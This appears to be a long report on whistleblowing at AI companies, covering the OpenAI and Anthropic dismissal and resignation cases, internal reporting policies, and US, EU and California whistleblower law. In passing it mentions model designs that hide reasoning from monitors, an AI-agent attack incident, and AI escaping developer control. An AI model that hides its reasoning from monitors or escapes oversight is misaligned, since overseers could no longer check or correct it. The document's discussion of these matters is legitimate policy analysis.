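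Whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. In a letter to Altman, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) worried that the agreements might be stopping staff from going to regulators. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and one of its co-founders said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

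### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI had also dismissed researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov that April for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner disputes the allegation. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending board members a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

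Aschenbrenner accepts that he sent a document outside the company. The remaining dispute is over whether it contained anything confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for sending it. Only OpenAI has the records that could answer the second question.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints in full, asks AI companies to commit to four principles:

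- They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or withhold vested equity from critics.
- They will give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
- They will support a culture of open criticism and let staff discuss risks in public, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
- They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

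OpenAI had already met much of the first demand when the letter appeared. The last demand is the hardest for an employer to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed, and the company couldn't undo the disclosure if the employee was wrong.

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president in charge of product policy, the rules for how people may use the company's products. In late 2025, OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed the plan. She also thought the company's safeguards against child exploitation material and its barriers between teenagers and adult content were too weak.

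OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Beiermeister had doubts about adult mode, and Thubron (2026) notes in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that the company's advisory council on well-being had also asked it to reconsider the launch.

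The dismissal came after the objection, but this is weak evidence of retaliation, because senior staff often object to plans and an employer has to investigate a discrimination complaint whoever it concerns. But a company can take a genuine complaint more seriously when its managers already want the person gone. To judge the case, an outsider would need the investigators' findings and information about how OpenAI treated other people who faced similar complaints, neither of which is public.

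### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report that appears in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute began with a technical question about monitoring AI models, which relies on the models writing out their reasoning. A 2025 paper led by Balesni and Korbak had argued that companies should keep that reasoning open to inspection. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

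Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that asked companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

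Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak said he had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. He also said he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said that the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. Some of the three had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later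 OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

#### The reasons each researcher heard

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) report what the three researchers posted about their dismissals. The table combines those posts with what the researchers told the Wall Street Journal.

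| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He had permission and removed company secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

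Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. That suggests OpenAI objected to something Wang did with the email, but the company has not said what. Wang says she did not share the message.

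In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the researchers denied being the source of the article about Astra. They said they had acted within the working norms of the time and that board members and top executives had known about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, honour its promise to bring in outside auditors, and protect open discussion between its safety staff and other researchers.

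OpenAI answered the next day with a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full. OpenAI referred to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said that it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

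#### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides agree that the researchers had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI praised their willingness to challenge ideas. Nobody disputes that Korbak's job involved METR or that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. The two sides disagree about whether any of the three shared confidential information and whether their concerns contributed to the decision. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to reporters.

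The public evidence fits at least three explanations. One or more of the researchers may have leaked a secret. They may have leaked nothing but used channels that OpenAI does not allow. Or OpenAI may have removed three critics by enforcing a rule that many people break. The disappearing messages make it harder to tell which explanation is right, since they could have proved a leak or cleared the researchers. Korbak said that using them is a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If he is right, the most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference.

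#### Developments since October

Texas congressman Greg Casar, who led the 29 October letter, and his colleagues asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit does not depend on the dismissals, but Bonta blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that it had investigated its models' behaviour openly and that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major developer has, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the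 allegations.

One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR. This has not happened so far, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Employees who resign before speaking can no longer lose their jobs for what they say. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, did this on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also said many executives and senior researchers sound measured in the press but express fear in private.

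Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before his stock would have started to vest. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he still held equity in OpenAI, so he stood to gain financially from the success of a company he was also criticising. He therefore probably didn't speak out for money, though his claims could still be wrong.

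He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but that he was worried about where the whole industry was heading. His resignation is evidence of what a well-informed employee believed, and what he said his colleagues believed, but he disclosed no hidden incident and gave regulators nothing specific to investigate.

His colleagues' reactions support the part of Coxon's claim about private fear. A New York Times report in The Irish Times, based on interviews with a dozen employees of AI companies, quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Safety researchers at OpenAI and Google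 DeepMind also spoke out that week. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. Milliken and colleagues found a similar fear of being labelled when they interviewed employees in other industries.

Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman agreed. Coxon's post was only partly responsible, because the Hugging Face incident had already alarmed many people. But the post received more than 115 million views, and concerns that staff had been discussing in private for months became a public question for their employers.

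Resigning to get a safety concern heard has drawbacks. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic lost a researcher who was worried about safety, and he could no longer see from the inside what the company does next. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who stay to ask how they can use their leverage.

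### What the companies' policies promise

OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a much longer version in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, which covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That document sets out the safeguards Anthropic says it will have in place as its models become more capable.

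| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for OpenAI | Employees, board members and, it seems, research partners |
| Main recipient | Compliance team, or a manager, HR, Legal or Security for misconduct | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |

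Anthropic has separate policies for other kinds of wrongdoing but had not published them when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed the document. AIWI is a Berlin nonprofit that advises AI staff who are thinking of reporting a concern. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

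OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety differently. When an employee reports misconduct such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, appoints an investigator if the allegation is credible, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some kinds of complaint, staff may check about a month after the case closes whether the employee has suffered retaliation.

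The Compliance team handles an AI safety concern, such as a gap in testing, without a formal investigation. It asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then send the matter up to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. Suppose an engineer reports that some test runs have no monitoring. If the responsible vice president knew this and accepted the risk, Compliance could close the case without deciding whether the risk was acceptable. This approach makes some sense, because a compliance officer is in no position to overrule researchers on a technical question. But it would not help much when the people in charge are making the mistake, as Thiokol's managers did the night before the Challenger launch.

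The policy promises protection from retaliation to anyone who reports in good faith to a regulator, the police, Congress or another public authority, even if they haven't told OpenAI first. METR and Redwood are not public authorities. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so an employee who takes a concern to an outside safety group without permission could be reported for misconduct. An appendix for the European Union notes that the law there may protect disclosures to the press or campaign groups in limited circumstances, and extends protection to former employees.

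#### How outsiders rate them

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the updated policy as the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. AIWI judges that OpenAI wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It praises the deadlines and the separate category for safety concerns. However, it finds no way for employees to appeal an outcome, no clear sign that the promises are legally binding, and no figures on how many people use the system or what happens to their reports.

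Other companies disclose less. When AIWI made its assessment, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies on safety, found no public policy at Alibaba beyond a code of ethics under which staff are to report violations to a compliance officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the questions on whistleblowing. In the survey behind the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), all four companies that answered said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain that a violation occurred. The institute could not compare most of the self-reported answers with a public document.

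The Information reports that when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

Even a good whistleblowing policy is weak evidence of how a company treats people. Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and their contracts often state that internal policies don't limit that power. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy, though it gives no figure. The Mid Staffordshire trust had a whistleblowing policy and gave every employee a card explaining it.

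AIWI goes further and warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research finding that over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because it doesn't account for how many whistleblowers report internally. If 95 per cent of them report internally first, they would make up 95 per cent of retaliation cases even if going to a regulator were just as risky. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first is sensible even without this statistic.

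### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to guard their designs. Finding a new design can take years of work and huge amounts of computing power, but a rival who learns how it works may be able to copy it with far less of both. When OpenAI (2026) announced its policy, it also cited national security as a reason to keep trade secrets out of public disclosures. Espionage is a real possibility. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that, a few weeks earlier, a Saudi national had been arrested over the alleged bugging of sensitive OpenAI meetings.

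Secrecy can serve safety as well as profit. If a technique makes a model more capable but harder to monitor, a leak could encourage every competitor to adopt it. Pachocki worried about this kind of race after the article on Astra. Anthropic made a similar exception in October, when it gave METR's staff access much like an employee's. It told its own staff not to share model architectures with them because the risk of a leak was too high.

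A safety role also cannot protect someone from ever being dismissed. If raising a concern gave permanent protection, an employee who expected to lose her job could raise one first. A company that tolerated leaks from its safety researchers would probably start hiding its plans from them, and they would then be the last to notice a dangerous design.

These arguments justify strict rules about what staff may share, but they also make it more important that staff know the rules. Even if OpenAI is entirely right about the three researchers, a colleague who knew that they had sent a particular secret to an outsider could avoid doing the same and keep talking to METR. But colleagues who know only that the three lost their jobs after a "breach of trust" have to guess what is forbidden, and the safest guess is to avoid outside safety groups altogether. If nobody explains a justified dismissal, it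 can therefore silence people almost as effectively as an unjustified one.

Korbak says that this is happening, and that former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and OpenAI says that spirited and critical debates about safety take place there every day. An independent, anonymous survey of the staff could test both claims. OpenAI researchers commented publicly after Coxon's resignation, but those comments can't settle the matter because they were made before the dismissals.

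OpenAI's main reason for not explaining more is that it keeps individual employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, since doing so might embarrass the researchers or reveal the confidential information. But it does not explain why the three researchers, by their account, never received a written statement of what information they had mishandled. OpenAI could give dismissed employees such a statement and let them appeal to someone outside the management chain, who could examine the evidence in confidence.

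## What whistleblower law protects

Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, so an employee who loses her job after reporting a danger has little legal recourse unless a specific statute forbids the dismissal. OSHA alone handles complaints under more than 20 such statutes, and each protects only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. If two researchers find the same fault in an AI model, and one tells her manager while the other tells a journalist, the law may protect only the first.

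### Five questions to ask about a statute

A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation. Five questions determine whether a report qualifies and how much the protection is worth:

1. Whom does the statute cover? Contractors, former employees and people in certain jobs may fall outside it.
2. What content does it protect? Many statutes protect only reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous practice may be legal.
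3. Which recipients count? A report to a regulator usually qualifies, and one to a newspaper usually does not.
4. What must each side prove?
5. What is the remedy? The employee may get her job back, or money, or only her legal fees.

An employee who fails on coverage, content or recipient loses even if the employer plainly punished her for speaking.

A whistleblower does not usually have to be right about the danger. Most statutes require a reasonable belief, which means that she sincerely believed what she reported and that someone with her training and information could have believed it too. Suppose an engineer sees that the monitoring software on a test run was off for a week and reports that the run was unmonitored. If a second monitor she had never heard of was running all along, her belief was wrong but reasonable, though it probably wasn't reasonable if she had installed that monitor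 herself.

The employee must also connect the report to the punishment. Under a strict rule, she must show that she would have kept her job had she not made the report. Many whistleblower statutes require her to show only that the report was a contributing factor, one that played some part in the decision. Under this test, a manager who dismisses an engineer partly because she is often late and partly because her report annoyed him would have to defend the decision. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employee suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses this test, does not also have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

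The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of ordinary civil cases. If the court thinks it 60 per cent likely that the employer would have dismissed her for lateness alone, the employer would meet the ordinary standard but not this one. The higher standard is easier to justify because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

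### Laws written for financial fraud

Five laws now in force matter most to staff at AI developers.

| Law | Who | Content | Recipients | What the employee must show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Staff of public companies and their contractors | Several kinds of fraud; breaches of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Report contributed to the penalty | Job back, back pay, other losses |
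| Dodd-Frank Act (US, 2010) | People who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Breaches of securities law | SEC | Employer acted because of the report | Job back, double back pay |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU, 2019) | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | She reported and then suffered harm | Varies by country |
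| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Certain safety staff at AI developers | Catastrophic risk; breaches of the state's AI safety law | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Report contributed to the penalty | Court orders, legal fees, remedies under other laws |
| Labor Law section 740 (New York, amended 2021) | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers, public bodies | Employer acted because of the report | Job back, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |

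Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron, and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. Dodd-Frank offers whistleblowers a better remedy but is harder to qualify for. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an accountant who tells her boss about a fraud and is fired before going to the SEC has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

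Neither act mentions AI, and a report that a model is dangerous qualifies only if it also concerns fraud or a breach of securities rules, as it may if the company has misled investors about safety. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the document that Anthropic filed with the SEC before selling shares to the public, which warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An Anthropic employee who reasonably believes that the company has misdescribed its safeguards to shareholders could now report a securities violation. But a company that tells investors its product may be catastrophic has not deceived them about that, so a candid warning makes securities law less useful to someone who wants to report the danger itself.

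SEC Rule 21F-17 also forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval, although the SEC knew of nobody the warning had stopped. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing staff give up any reward for whistleblowing.

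The whistleblowers' complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements relied on this rule. It is strong within its limits, since the SEC can penalise a company for the contract itself, even if the contract hasn't stopped anyone from reporting. But it protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. A company could still use a contract to stop a researcher from telling a newspaper about a practice that is dangerous but legal.

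### The European directive and the AI Act

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, data protection and public health. Before 2 August 2026, an employee worried about an AI model was covered only if the concern fell into one of those fields. Since then, Article 87 of the AI Act has also applied the directive to breaches of that act. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so failing to deal with a serious danger may be a breach that staff can report.

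To be protected under the directive, an employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it. She then has to show only that she made the report and suffered some harm, such as dismissal. The law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons for its actions. This is easier for her than the American rule, under which she must first produce evidence that the report contributed to the harm.

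The directive can also protect someone who goes public. She must first have reported to an authority and received no appropriate response within a set time, usually three months. This requirement does not apply if she has reasonable grounds to think that the public is in imminent danger, that the authority would not deal with the problem, or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation. A contract cannot take these rights away. She is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed that she had to break it to reveal the wrongdoing.

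But 27 countries each implement the directive through their own laws, so penalties and compensation vary by country. The directive is also of little use to a researcher whose whole career is in San Francisco.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which the law defines as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Summaries of its whistleblower section differ, and several leave out important parts.

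The section protects a "covered employee", defined narrowly in the text on FindLaw as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but excludes contractors and any engineer who notices a danger while working on something else. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

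A covered employee can qualify for protection by reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The bill's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires the harm to come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

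The catastrophic-risk test sets a threshold for the size of the possible disaster, but no minimum probability beyond "material". A researcher who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model will help somebody release a virus that kills 1,000 people may therefore have a concern that qualifies. If a researcher is almost certain that a chatbot's bad advice will lead 200 users to harm themselves over a year, that concern does not qualify, because the injuries would happen in separate conversations. Most of the concerns that OpenAI's staff had about the flattering version of GPT-4o, or about teenagers and adult content, would fall outside the test for the same reason.

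The employee can also qualify by reporting a breach of the act itself, which requires no minimum number of potential deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) overlook this route in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reasonably believes that her company skipped a test promised in its framework can report that without predicting how many people might die.

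Older state law fills part of the gap in coverage. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law, and SB 53 expressly leaves it in place for people who are not covered employees. A recruiter who learns that her company has lied about catastrophic risk can therefore rely on section 1102.5, but neither law protects her if she learns about a catastrophic danger that is legal.

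The section, as worded on FindLaw, forbids any contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. It does not forbid non-disparagement agreements in general, so a company may still stop former staff from criticising it in the press. The provision on temporary court orders may be the most useful one for a dismissed employee. A judge can grant such an order when there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and can keep it in force during an appeal. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on other staff. The section authorises legal fees but sets no formula for lost pay.

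### New York's broader test

New York's Labor Law does not mention AI, but in some ways it is more useful to an AI researcher than SB 53. Since January 2022 it has protected employees who report any practice they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not the practice is illegal. It sets no minimum number of deaths and applies regardless of the employee's job title. The chatbot researcher who expected 200 separate injuries would have a good argument for protection in New York.

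The law protects reports to managers and public bodies. Before going to a public body, employees must generally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer, unless an exception applies, such as when they reasonably fear that a manager would destroy evidence. An employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for other reasons, and the law does not require clear and convincing evidence of this.

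### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal statute protects private-sector AI staff who report a danger that breaks no law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect them. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

The bill covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. There are three kinds of protected content:

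- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system

The bill's provision on substantial dangers covers failures to respond to them, a condition that summaries tend to omit. If a researcher reports a danger that she knows her company is already handling well, the bill does not protect her. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a researcher does not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

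An employee who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. A contract cannot waive these rights, and an employer cannot force her into arbitration first. Arbitration is a private hearing that replaces a court case, and many American employment contracts require it. The ban matters for safety as well as fairness because arbitration can keep evidence of a danger out of public view. For AI researchers, much would also depend on whether a court counted lost equity as pay.

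The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the time limit for a claim as six years, but that limit applies to lawsuits and drops to three years once the employee knows the relevant facts. Under the U.S. Senate text, an employee can sue only after complaining to the Department of Labor and waiting 180 days without a final decision. The bill takes its procedure for that first complaint from a law for airline workers, which gives them 90 days to file. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could therefore miss the deadline for the first complaint.

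The bill also takes its burdens of proof from the airline law. An employee would only need to show that whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the employer's action, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The bill explicitly applies these burdens to complaints at the Department of Labor but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not explicitly apply them to lawsuits. A court would probably apply them there too, though an employer could argue against it.

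#### What supporters want

The sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act say that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI staff from going to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Advocates argue that AI staff should have protection specific to their industry, as nuclear and airline workers do (Whistleblower Network News, *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*). The comparison is good because a mistake in any of these industries can endanger many people who never agreed to the risk.

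Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, but think it does not yet deal with all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. Unlike Dodd-Frank, it offers no reward for information and gives no agency the power to fine a company over a silencing contract before the contract has harmed anyone. An employee who ignored such a contract would probably win in court, but she would have to know that and be willing to risk a lawsuit. Reports to outside safety groups and the press would also remain unprotected, as they are under SB 53.

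#### Where the bill stands

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. The amendment never came to a vote. Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* reports that on 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on moving ahead with the defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed.

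In late September Grassley tried to speed up the original bill through unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and on 5 November The Legal 500 still described the bill as pending.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December members of Congress were still trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the final defence bill. The whistleblower protections could in principle be added too. Otherwise the whistleblower bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

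Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the protection California already has. The House bill, which covers the most powerful AI systems, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of its authors is reworking it to override only weaker state laws. Anthropic circulated a draft in October that would also override SB 53, but said after criticism that it would revise that part. If Congress cancelled SB 53's safety duties but kept its whistleblower section, staff could still report catastrophic risks but not breaches of those duties, which would no longer exist.

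### Secrets, vague standards and lawsuits

AI companies' main objection to whistleblower laws is that staff could expose trade secrets. The risk is small when staff report to a government agency with experience of keeping secrets. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and directs the attorney general to "strongly consider" trade secrets and national security before passing them on. A 2016 federal law already protects people who reveal a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no matching provision for reports of dangers that break no law, and it protects only "lawful" acts. A company could therefore argue that a researcher acted unlawfully by describing a secret design to a regulator to explain such a danger. Congress could settle this by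 adding a one-sentence provision to cover these disclosures.

Another objection is that nobody knows what counts as a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. Federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and the appeals court that hears their cases considers how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A court can assess these factors for a road with too few police patrols, because there are accident records. Assessing them is harder for an AI model that might one day escape control, because well-informed researchers give very different probabilities. A court might therefore have to accept almost any competent researcher's fear as reasonable. That would be a serious defect if the law forced companies to act on every warning, but the law only stops them from punishing the person who gave it.

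The objection about lawsuits is stronger. An employer might settle with an underperforming employee who raised a concern only to save her job, rather than try to meet the clear-and-convincing standard. The federal bill would also reach far beyond AI developers. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes techniques such as machine learning, and the bill covers practically any business that pays a worker, so it could apply to a supermarket that plans its staff rotas with AI. A narrower definition would reduce the number of lawsuits, but a narrow law can easily leave out the people who see the danger, as the definition in SB 53 does.

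### Whether protection and rewards work

In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used changes in American states' unemployment benefits to test whether the cost of retaliation affects reporting. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly to the worker but don't directly change how safe a factory is. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with OSHA, as the simple model of speaking up predicts when C, the harm that punishment does, gets smaller. The result supports the idea behind whistleblower law, although unemployment benefits arrive soon after a dismissal and a court award may take years.

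Employees who complain of retaliation may never receive a remedy. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that 21 per cent of the retaliation complaints OSHA resolved in 2007 ended in the employee's favour, nearly all through settlements. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley and found that 3.6 per cent of employees won at the first stage. Many lost because officials decided that the law did not cover them or what they had reported, and Moberly thought that officials had sometimes read the statute too narrowly.

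These rates include weak complaints, so a person with a strong case has better odds. They are still low enough to matter to someone deciding whether to speak. If an employee has a 21 per cent chance of recovering half of what she loses, the law reduces her expected loss from punishment by only about a tenth. The law may help her more by deterring employers from punishing anyone, but how often that happens cannot be measured from complaint figures.

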